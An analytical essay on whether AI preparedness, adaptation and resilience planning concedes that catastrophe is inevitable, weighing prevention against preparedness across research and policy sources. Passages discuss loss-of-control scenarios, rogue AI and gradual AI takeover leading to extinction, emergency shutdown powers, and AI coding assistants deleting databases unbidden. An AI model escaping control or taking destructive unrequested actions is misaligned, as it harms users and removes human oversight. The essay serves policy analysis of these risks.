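# Does talk of AI preparedness concede that catastrophe is inevitable?

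## What the objection says and what the reply says

AI preparedness is advance planning for harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. It includes emergency plans for AI-assisted cyberattacks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and protocols for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop it. Governments, AI companies and campaigners increasingly talk about preparedness and the related ideas of "resilience" and "adaptation". Some critics think this language concedes that catastrophe is coming and that the public can only brace for it. Defenders answer that people can plan for a disaster while working hard to prevent it, and that governments will often agree to preparedness plans when they won't agree to preventive measures.

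In a typical proposal from RAND, the American research organisation, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that comprehensive emergency response protocols could limit the damage if an advanced model escaped control and disrupted essential services. Gruetzemacher (2026), who drew up a similar framework at the Transformative Futures Institute, observes that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once it has begun. His framework covers containing and neutralising the system, and the infrastructure and institutions that would keep the event from becoming a catastrophe.

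David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, makes nearly the reverse of the usual complaint about resilience work. He thinks its planners expect too little disaster. He was answering a survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), which drew more than 200 essays on how societies might cope with AI. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) objected that the survey's questions "seem premised on the continued existence of humans". He wrote that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and that the main thing to do now is to ban the development of more powerful AI systems by international agreement. He considers extinction quite possibly more likely than not, though not certain. Field (2026), in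 *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI-augmented minds*, also takes the danger seriously and has written papers with Krueger, but he answered the same survey by urging wide error margins and more capacity to adapt.

### Four words and one power grid

Suppose a company's tests show that a model it is training can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and write working code to exploit them. The company can halt training, keep the model in-house, or delay release until safeguards reliably stop the model from helping attackers. It can also protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, from theft. A government could order any of these steps. They are all forms of prevention, meaning action that stops a dangerous AI system from being built, released or stolen.

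If prevention fails, or a rival publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, the capability can spread from its first developer to many users, which is called diffusion. Grid operators can still use the same kind of model to find and repair flaws in their own software, take control systems off the internet, and require a second person's approval for dangerous commands. This is adaptation, which means changing society so that a given AI capability does less harm once in use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi and colleagues, describes it as a repeating cycle of identifying and assessing risks, identifying and assessing possible responses, then carrying out the suitable ones and measuring whether they work. Climate planners use similar cycles. Bernardi and colleagues expect the AI version to be harder, because the technology changes fast, its effects may be very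 large, and the path from using a model to the resulting damage can be indirect.

The utility also stocks spare transformers, practices restarting the grid after a blackout and decides beforehand who may order a shutdown. Hospitals store fuel for their generators. These measures are preparedness, meaning plans, equipment and institutions set up in advance to limit harm from an event that may happen. They are meant for use in an attack, whereas the adaptations change how the grid runs every day.

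When the attack comes, some districts lose power and others don't, and engineers may take two days or two weeks to restore it. These outcomes depend on the system's resilience, which is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm and recover from it. Adaptation and preparedness are ways to increase resilience.

In the argument over inevitability, the important distinction is between prevention, which acts on the AI system, and other measures, which act on the world around it. Some proposals fit both categories because they are emergency plans in form but act on the AI system itself. In July 2026 Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow models it judged too dangerous.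 The firms would have to build the technical means beforehand. British MPs want a comparable emergency power over data centres and AI systems, and TechRound reports that ControlAI, a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation, backs their amendment.

### The objection

Critics of preparedness talk tend to run together three arguments that need quite different evidence.

One form of the objection is that planning for an event implies that it will come. This is weak as logic, since people insure houses they don't expect to burn. It is stronger as an account of what listeners infer, especially when the planner could have prevented the event. In October 2026 Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) quoted an Axios story in which executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies "are privately gaming out scenarios" for a public and political revolt.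 According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026), a summary of the same story, AI leaders believe that a major real-world incident is inevitable within 6 to 12 months. Here the planning and the claim of inevitability come from the same people. But saying that some serious accident is bound to happen is a weaker claim than saying that catastrophe is, and neither is the same as saying that development or diffusion cannot be stopped. The scenarios, as described, also concern the companies' political troubles after the event rather than help for its victims.

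Another argument is that preparedness crowds out prevention. Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. A politician who has funded a response plan can say that the problem is being handled, and a reassured public may push less hard for limits on developers. This is often called moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take less care. The argument is a prediction about support for prevention, which could turn out false, and it doesn't depend on anyone believing that catastrophe is inevitable.

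The remaining argument is about who bears the burden, and it would hold even if preparedness worked well and crowded out nothing. In the grid example, the utility pays for repairs and spare transformers and households lose power, while the company that trained the model collects the revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, made a version of this complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous model capabilities, and moved the risk of mass persuasion by AI out of it. Mowshowitz accepted that much of the persuasion problem needs a response from society, but held that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He argued that society could not cope with the level of persuasive skill that the first version had rated Critical, even if it knew in advance and tried.

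His point is partly about fairness and partly about ability, because only the developer can test the model early and withhold it. A defender of preparedness can accept the point about fairness and ask developers to pay for the spare transformers, but the point about ability is harder to answer with money.

### The reply

Defenders of preparedness start from the fact that safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some risks appear only after release, when a model is used in new settings and interacts with other systems in ways no developer can control. It presents resilience as a complement to technical safeguards and part of "defence in depth", the engineering practice of putting several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt.

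The reply holds only if preparedness reduces risk by more than crowding out raises it. If prevention fails with probability *p*, and preparedness then fails with probability *q*, the chance of serious harm is *p* × *q*. With invented figures of 10% for *p* and 20% for *q*, preparedness cuts the risk from 10% to 2%. If preparing crowds out prevention and raises *p* to *p′*, society ends up worse off only when *p′* × *q* exceeds the original *p*. With *q* at 20%, prevention would have to fail more than half the time before preparedness did net damage. If preparedness fails 90% of the time, a rise in *p* from 10% to anything above about 11% is enough. Where no recovery is possible, as with the extinction that worries Krueger, *q* is 1, so any crowding out raises the risk with no offsetting benefit.

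So the layers reply and the crowding-out objection can both be sound, for different harms. Much depends on *q*, and nobody has a good figure for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". The two layers may also fail together, since a model capable enough to get past its developer's safeguards may also get past the emergency team.

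A more political reply is that preparedness can win support more easily. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, accepted that the Trump administration prefers innovation to restrictive regulation, but argued that there is still a need to assess risks and prepare for them. It also argued that uncertainty about the worst scenarios calls for informed policymakers and a fast response. An official who would never agree to slow the companies down might support that. The critic of burden-shifting can reply that preparedness wins support because it requires so little of the companies.

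Some defenders go further and argue that preparing helps prevention by making the danger vivid. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) contains a more measured version of this argument. The study examines how the US federal government could detect and respond to AI-related threats to national security, including loss of control, and it lists better monitoring and prediction of AI progress among the benefits of preparing. An official who writes the plan must find out what the warning signs look like and who would act on them. She may also find the point after which no response would work, which is a very strong argument for prevention.

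On this account, the same activity would have the opposite effect to crowding out. Both effects could occur in different audiences, with planners growing more alarmed and the public, which hears only that a plan exists, growing calmer. The speed of the kill-switch bill doesn't settle the matter. It is evidence that a real incident, rather than a plan or a drill, can move legislators, since the bill's sponsors acted days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models.

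### The pandemic model

Pandemic planners have long had to prepare for something severe without knowing its form or date, and AI planners recognised that they faced the same problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* draws on pandemic planning for that reason, alongside counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. The methods carry over in outline. Health agencies watch for unusual clusters of illness and keep supplies that work against many pathogens, and an AI emergency office would likewise watch for unusual capabilities and rehearse responses that suit more than one kind of failure. The two fields also overlap directly, because one harm people fear from AI is that it will help someone make a pathogen.

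The main difference between pandemics and AI is that most pathogens arise in nature, while companies choose to build AI. A health ministry that plans for a new influenza strain concedes nothing, because nobody could have decided against the strain. A plan for a dangerous model raises the question of why anyone is allowed to build it. This difference matters less to those with little influence over the decision, since a utility in a small country has about as little control over a model trained abroad as over a virus. Pandemic specialists also disagree about how to divide effort between stopping outbreaks and responding to them, so the analogy offers no agreed lesson.

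### How loosely people use the words

The definitions above are simplified, and people in the field don't keep to them. Woollaston's IT Pro article *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) reported that UK searches for "AI resilience" had risen 4,500% in a year. More than 50 experts gave her their views and did not entirely agree on what the term means. Three of its uses have little to do with surviving a catastrophe. Backup teams use it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent has corrupted or deleted something, security staff to mean treating each agent as a new kind of identity, and governance staff to mean having proof to show regulators.

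Researchers also define resilience differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting, while Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to keep the adaptation cycle going. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension within resilience between coping, which preserves the system as it was, and adapting, which can mean replacing it. After the attack on the grid, coping would mean rebuilding the old network, while adapting could mean building a different one. In *The story of AI might be this*, Miller (2026), director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, ties resilience to detecting and dealing with dangers before they cause harm, which is close to prevention. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) uses "AI resilience" as the heading for AI literacy, workforce transition and deepfakes, and covers the safety of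 its most advanced models under another heading.

The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies it to events on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Krueger means extinction. Someone who says an AI catastrophe is probably coming may be making a fairly ordinary forecast or an appalling one, and the listener can't tell which from the word alone.

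The title of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may be the most confusing label, because most of what the framework contains is prevention. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also commits to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Preparedness in the ordinary sense appears in only two entries of the table of thresholds, where OpenAI undertakes to contribute to pandemic preparedness and to better cyberdefence.

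OpenAI was still using these thresholds in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for models meant for release for two weeks, and had put the largest training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI took these preventive steps under a document with "preparedness" in its name.

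The company also promised to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a text that mostly dates to 2023, prompted by models nearing its highest thresholds. Two days after the announcement, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), which Bilge wrote with Andrea Miotti for ControlAI, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, the group that judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. If the report is right, OpenAI lost part of its capacity for prevention that month.

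## Find out what a proposal assumes will happen

Most preparedness proposals contain a forecast, often in a subordinate clause. Whether a proposal concedes too much depends on what the forecast covers and whether the recommended measures depend on it. To check, a reader can mark every phrase that treats a future event as certain and note the event. The reader can then identify where each measure applies, from training a model to recovering from an attack, and ask whether it would still be worthwhile if the event were only possible.

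### Four claims under one word

An inevitability claim is a statement that something will happen whatever anyone decides. Four such claims are common in writing about AI, and people often shift between them within a paragraph.

The development claim is that someone will build advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a version of it in 2019, telling the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, published in the newsletter Obsolete (2025), treats the remark as a Silicon Valley mantra.

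The diffusion claim is that AI capabilities will spread beyond their first developers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) urge governments to prepare for the time when dangerous capabilities "inevitably become widely available". The accident claim is that some AI systems will fail, or some people will misuse them, with serious results. The published summary of Maharaj's talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (2025) makes this claim when it describes the need to prepare for "inevitable AI-related disasters". The catastrophe claim is that enormous harm will come whatever anyone does. People who write policy proposals rarely make this claim outright, because it would leave them little reason to propose anything.

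None of these claims follows from the one before it. A company can train a model and keep it in-house, so development doesn't guarantee diffusion. Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years, and only nine countries have them.

The step from diffusion to accidents comes closest to being automatic, since almost any widely used technology hurts somebody, but the harm needn't be large. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers and symbolic execution engines, programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone, including attackers, could download them, but they became standard tools of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the early internet was less safe, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites.

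Serious accidents can happen without becoming catastrophes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial institutions around the world, but the affected systems recovered.

The early steps toward a catastrophe can be very likely even when the catastrophe is not. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that someone develops a dangerous capability, a 90% chance that it then spreads, a 90% chance that a serious accident follows, and a 5% chance that the accident grows into a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is under 4%. There are also routes that don't involve spread. A model that escaped its developer's control could do enormous damage without ever having spread to users, so someone who expects catastrophe may have no view about whether dangerous capabilities will spread.

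People hold these claims in different combinations. Kapoor and Narayanan think diffusion is inevitable but that a society that invests in resilience can cope with it. Krueger fears extinction but thinks people could still prevent the development that would lead to it. A critic who treats Kapoor and Narayanan's "inevitable" as a prediction of doom has misread them.

### From training to recovery

The framework that Bernardi and colleagues proposed in 2024 is still the most useful one for working out where a measure would act. It describes five steps that lead to harm. Someone develops a capability, and it spreads to users. Someone uses it in a way that could do harm, deliberately or by accident. That use causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact such as deaths, economic loss or damage to national security.

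Society can act just before any of these steps. Bernardi and colleagues call action before development or diffusion "capability-modifying", because it changes which systems exist or who can access them. This includes prevention and safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Action at the later steps is adaptation, which has three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage after that harm occurs.

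Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. In the example, a criminal uses a new general-purpose model to write thousands of convincing messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, trying to get confidential files.

The company can practise avoidance by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find, and the state can do so by threatening prosecution. Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an act difficult, and deterrence by punishment, which penalises it. Punishment comes after the crime, but the threat of it counts as avoidance because it discourages people from committing the crime.

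If the messages go out anyway, defence means training staff to recognise them, installing tools that flag suspicious mail, and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign state, that state might copy the weapon or learn its weak points. One remedy is for the company to have planted false documents among the real ones beforehand. Another is for the government to make it less attractive for employees to work for the buyer, who may need their unwritten know-how to make sense of the documents.

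| Step on the path | A measure that acts just before it | The measure pays off only if |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company declines to train a model with a dangerous capability | Someone would otherwise have built it |
| Diffusion | A company releases a model in stages, or only through its own servers | The model exists and would otherwise spread |
| Use | Laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA | People with bad intentions can use the capability |
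| Initial harm | An employer trains staff to spot phishing | Someone attempts an attack |
| Impact | Hospitals install backup power and insurers compensate victims | An attack succeeds |

The right-hand column lists conditions, and people can adopt a measure without believing that its condition will come true. An employer who trains staff against phishing needs to think an attack reasonably likely, while a hospital with a generator can think an outage less likely than that. A proposal made up entirely of measures from the bottom rows may therefore rest on modest beliefs, or on the belief that the top rows are hopeless, and readers can't tell which from the measures alone.

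Bernardi and colleagues discuss adaptation while "holding fixed" which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. This lets them study one part of the problem without predicting how capabilities will spread, just as an economist can hold prices fixed to study the effect of income without predicting prices.

But the 2024 framework also rests on the prediction that capability-modifying measures become less feasible as the number of developers grows. The evidence was the falling price of any given level of performance. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. Governments that tried to control everyone developing models above a fixed level would eventually have to supervise private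 citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable.

They add that safeguards are unreliable. Some developers release models without any, small teams can cheaply strip them from models whose weights are public, and Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company shared it with researchers. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that lacks information about virology can't help a medical student with the subject.

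This premise is weaker than the diffusion claim because "less feasible" is a matter of degree. Bernardi and colleagues expect rules aimed at the most advanced models of the day to remain more workable than rules aimed at a fixed level of capability.

The adaptation cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out also depends on developers. Assessment needs information from before a system exists, such as registrations of large training runs, and from before its release, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. It also needs reports of how people use the system and what goes wrong. Much of this information can come only from the companies. Choosing responses may mean inventing something new, as engineers invented the airbag, and considering how much useful activity it would hinder.

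Society can fail to carry out the responses because the public doesn't understand the danger, institutions lack money or skill, or governments don't coordinate. Serious action on smoking came decades after it was generally known to kill. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend staged release as part of their plan for living with diffusion, to slow it and give society more time.

The categories also overlap more than the map suggests. Another of their examples is a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more high-stakes decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Under avoidance, they suggest barring AI from such decisions until it has proved trustworthy, as regulators do with new medicines. Under defence, they include research to make AI systems act as people wish, which is work on the AI system itself. A reader who takes "adaptation" in a title as a sign of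 resignation could miss both proposals.

### What became of the framework

Jamie Bernardi restated the case for general readers in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, with road safety as the main precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and he credits speed limits, awareness campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving, along with crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags. The last three are changes to the car, so his own framework would put them closer to modifying the capability than to adapting to it. The history therefore supports doing both.

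The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure resilience. It defines an outcome, such as resilience to a particular forecast shock, then identifies the capacities that should affect it and chooses measurable indicators. The capacities are vulnerability (background conditions such as population health), coping (such as emergency services), and adaptive capacity (longer-term policy). The first trial assessed Australia.

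In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) then adapted the method to assess companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that a company adds to society's vulnerability just by having products that reach many people, and can add to its coping capacity by giving customers tools to detect and recover from failures. They tested the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what Microsoft promises than of what it does.

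Simons and colleagues also raise the objection to their own term, "resilience". Technology companies have taken up the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Simons and colleagues warn that this use can reinforce the idea that technology is inevitable and pass responsibility to people downstream, who must then "adjust". They respond by returning to the social-science meaning, under which communities can also transform the institutions that expose them to harm, and by insisting that people have the most choice when a technology first arrives. This response works for readers of the paper, but companies can still use the word in the other sense.

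A more practical answer is to make release depend on resilience. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. It measures exposure by combining the setting in which people will use the model, who might attack with it, and what it enables them to do. Society's resilience determines how much exposure is acceptable, so the same model can be safe enough to release in one society but not in another, or too dangerous this year but acceptable later. This approach treats diffusion as a decision that depends on a test, not as inevitable. It also gives a company that is keen to release a model a reason to speak well of society's defences.

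### Reading the sentences

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, is good to practise on because its wording is careful in some places and loose in others. The writer, who has spent five years in emergency humanitarian response, says "Prevention remains essential" and calls for continued spending on safety research and testing, but also warns that incidents "(when they inevitably do occur) could cause avoidable catastrophic harms".

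In the warning, accidents are inevitable but catastrophe is not, because the harms are "avoidable" and only "could" follow. A hurried reader will probably remember "inevitably" and "catastrophic".

The evidence for the accident claim is good for small incidents, since AI coding assistants have deleted databases without being told to. Elsewhere in the post, the writer moves from incidents to "major safety failures" and then to "high-impact" events, for which the deleted databases are little evidence. For these larger events the writer relies on Chernobyl, Fukushima, the 2008 financial crisis and the AI companies' poor record of self-restraint. Relying on that record means predicting the behavior of people who could act differently. Near the end, the writer accepts that the prediction of a major AI emergency within 20 years could be wrong, but adds that the history of complex systems suggests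 some substantial failures are inevitable.

The post's biggest assumption, made without argument, is that the world will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Its writer hopes the path there will be nearly free of incidents but doubts that this is possible. The post is more tentative about the spread of AI, and takes from Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the view that models "could be widely proliferated within a few years".

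The writer wants governments to name officials whom others can reach around the clock, check whether the law lets them order a shutdown, standardise incident reports, run drills, and coordinate through the United Nations or a similar body. All of these measures would be worth having even if a major emergency had only, say, a one-in-five chance. The plan would stay the same if "when they inevitably do occur" were changed to "if they occur".

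The plan is modeled on a system that aid agencies set up after the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, in which one agency leads on shelter, another on health, and another on telecommunications. This helps explain why the plan says "when". Tsunamis will keep happening, so the word is accurate for them, and a writer who has worked in such a system may also use it for AI, even though companies choose to build AI.

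The choice between "if" and "when" does matter to readers, though. "If prevention fails" implies that people are trying to prevent the event and might succeed, and it prompts readers to ask who let prevention fail. "When prevention fails" also implies an attempt, but predicts that it will fail. "When it happens" leaves out prevention altogether, so the event seems outside anyone's control. A single "when" proves little, since English also uses the word for things that happen now and then, as in "when a fuse blows". Bernardi asks in the opening line of his restatement what the backup plan is "when model safeguards fail", and a paragraph later what defence there would be "if its safeguards fail". He presumably meant the same thing by both.

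RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes a search for "no regret" investments that would benefit society "regardless of whether a new risk materializes". This standard needs no forecast, and it is a good one for measures such as better disease monitoring. But the same passage ends by urging that tools be ready long before "that crisis arrives", wording that implies a crisis will come. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on policy for downloadable models, recommends preparing but denies that this is "a concession to failure" and says it must reinforce efforts to govern AI, never replace them. Its reason for preparing is that even the strongest safeguards can't remove every threat, a form of the accident claim that few people would dispute.

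Some proposals do depend on the claim that an outcome is inevitable. For example, a proposal might recommend against limits on downloadable models because their spread is unstoppable. Changing "will spread" to "may spread" would remove the reason for that recommendation, so the proposal needs evidence that the spread can't be stopped. Krueger and AlgorithmWatch mainly argue against proposals of this kind.

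### The case against inevitability

In *AI is not inevitable* (2025), Krueger predicts that as people come to understand the danger, the only remaining argument against stopping AI will be that it can't be stopped. He replies that the technical means exist and the obstacles are political. Progress in AI depends on enormous quantities of specialised chips that few companies can make, so governments could get rid of the advanced chips and the factories that produce them.

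He gave the details in April 2026, in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*. Only TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind, and China's SMIC further back. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with lenses from the German company Zeiss, and most of the high-quality silicon comes from one mining district in North Carolina. Most finished chips are in data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

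Krueger proposes an international agreement under which countries could check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people well to hand in stray chips. Governments might also have to watch former chip engineers, which he thinks falls far short of mass surveillance. He expects that agreement between the United States and China could bring most other countries along, and he sees the United States as the main obstacle.

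Krueger says consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved lately, but his plan doesn't specify how much ordinary chip-making would have to stop. Chips are also only one source of AI progress. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, attributes recent progress to better chips, longer training runs on more of them, and better algorithms. Because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, it concludes that preventing superintelligence for decades comes close to stopping AI research entirely.

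Even so, the plan answers the strong form of the development claim, that development will happen whatever anyone decides. If some set of decisions would stop or greatly slow development, that claim is false. Development may still be very likely, since governments may never make those decisions. But that leaves a reason to lobby, which there would not be if development were inevitable.

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the effects of automated systems, object to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances on a course of its own. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that a speculative guess that AGI may exist one day comes to be treated as a given, and every other policy choice must then fit around it. They think AGI should instead be treated as one possible outcome of policy, which governments may promote or avoid.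 When it is treated as a given, citizens stop debating which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits, and debate only how to make superintelligence safe, "given that it is coming".

Müller and Spielkamp criticize the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that for business to go on as usual, several current trends in AI "must effectively grind to a halt". MacAskill and Moorhouse were forecasting from trends and said what would prove them wrong, so calling this determinism seems a little unfair. Müller and Spielkamp's criticism is stronger when applied to people who cite such forecasts as settled. They and Krueger make awkward allies, because they think talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, while he thinks it deserves far more attention.

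In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on injustice. They concluded that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes.

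The paper examines only one text per camp, so it offers a reading rather than a survey, and that reading depends heavily on the word "unless". A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient unless it is treated is not a fatalist. The paper's remarks on government are more troubling for preparedness. It cites earlier research in which the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany presented AI as inevitable, and it describes Britain's AI Security Institute as accepting that models will keep growing more powerful. It doesn't claim to know how the idea reached officials.

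### Why restriction might not hold

The best reply to Krueger is about what it would take to enforce a ban, not about the word "inevitable". Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get round. Even so, containing them took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are public, rival states can match the leaders within months, and downloadable models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

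To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, governments would have to license models and restrict downloadable ones. They might end up controlling what researchers publish and where they travel. Each new technology could then bring demands for similar controls. When the United States tried to restrict encryption software, it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan also think a ban would be brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had relied on the ban would have few other defences.

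In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading gets harder with time. Matching the best model available at a given moment costs more each year, but the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly once anyone has achieved it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in anyone's soil. Terrorists need only the fixed capability, so trying to keep it from them permanently would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

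*Small models, big threats* (2026) supports part of this. It finds that the amount of computing used is an increasingly limited proxy for a model's danger, so a rule that covers only the largest training runs will miss small models that can do harm. The paper also raises a problem for the other side, because using AI to design and deploy a bioweapon may be much easier than using it to produce a vaccine and get it to a whole population.

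Little of Toner's argument seems to apply to Krueger's plan, which targets the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that train the leading models. Toner says explicitly that her argument doesn't cover frontier targets or the risk that AI itself takes over. She thinks restricting chips is useless against someone with eight of them in a basement but much more realistic against clusters of that size.

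The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck also applies more to copying a model than to building the first one. Costs are falling partly because hardware is improving, so dismantling the chip industry would slow the trend that makes restriction hard, though better algorithms would continue to cut costs. Krueger concedes that his plan becomes less effective over time, as chip technology spreads, more chips enter circulation, and downloadable models improve.

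The claim that AI will spread anyway is strong for a capability that several companies' models already have, and strongest once the weights are public. It is much weaker for capabilities that nobody has built, so a proposal that relies on this claim should specify the capabilities in question.

The speed of diffusion is also a problem for the people who stress it, because it leaves less time to prepare. Toner calls the gap between the first model with a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. In 2025 she thought a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster would often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. A utility that needs two years to replace its control software benefits little from three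 months' warning. Toner accepts that buffers may be too short and favours limited restrictions to lengthen them.

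## Work out which harms preparedness can reduce

A utility with three months' warning may not have time to replace its control software, but it can still restart the grid after an attack. Recovery is impossible after human extinction. People who put resilience first and people who want to ban more powerful AI often have different disasters in mind, and specifying which harm they mean would resolve much, but not all, of their disagreement.

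### The extinction argument

In his January 2026 survey answer, Krueger expects AI systems to surpass human intelligence in all areas within roughly five years unless the world changes course. Humanity could then lose all power over its future and die out. This might happen quickly, through a "rogue AI", or gradually, as AI takes over the work and decisions that now give people their influence. Work on recovery would be wasted if nobody were left to recover. Krueger grants that measures other than a ban may lower the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

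The point about recovery is hard to dispute, since spare transformers, hospital generators and insurance only help survivors. But the argument is conditional, and it only supports a ranking of priorities. Suppose extinction has a 55% chance, which fits Krueger's view that it could be more likely than not. In the other 45% of futures people are still alive, perhaps after severe cyberattacks or an engineered epidemic, and the generators would help them. If an hour of a minister's time could bring a ban noticeably closer, that hour is better spent on the ban than on generators, but this is no reason to cancel generators that a hospital would buy anyway.

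Some preparedness also works before the point of no return. A team that rehearses isolating an escaped model, as Gruetzemacher's framework recommends, is trying to stop an event that might end in extinction. On the gradual route, regulators may have years in which to keep AI out of decisions it can't yet make reliably. We can only guess how much such measures could achieve against a system far more capable than the responders, and Krueger presumably thinks very little. His argument is strongest against measures that start to work only after the catastrophe has happened.

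### The case for resilience first

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay to answer the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking through executive orders or emergency declarations. Krueger's ban would act on an anticipated harm and bind companies that intend no harm, though countries that ratified a treaty would be using the ordinary process. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such measures, but they ask for a stronger justification, especially where resilience could achieve the same result with less restriction.

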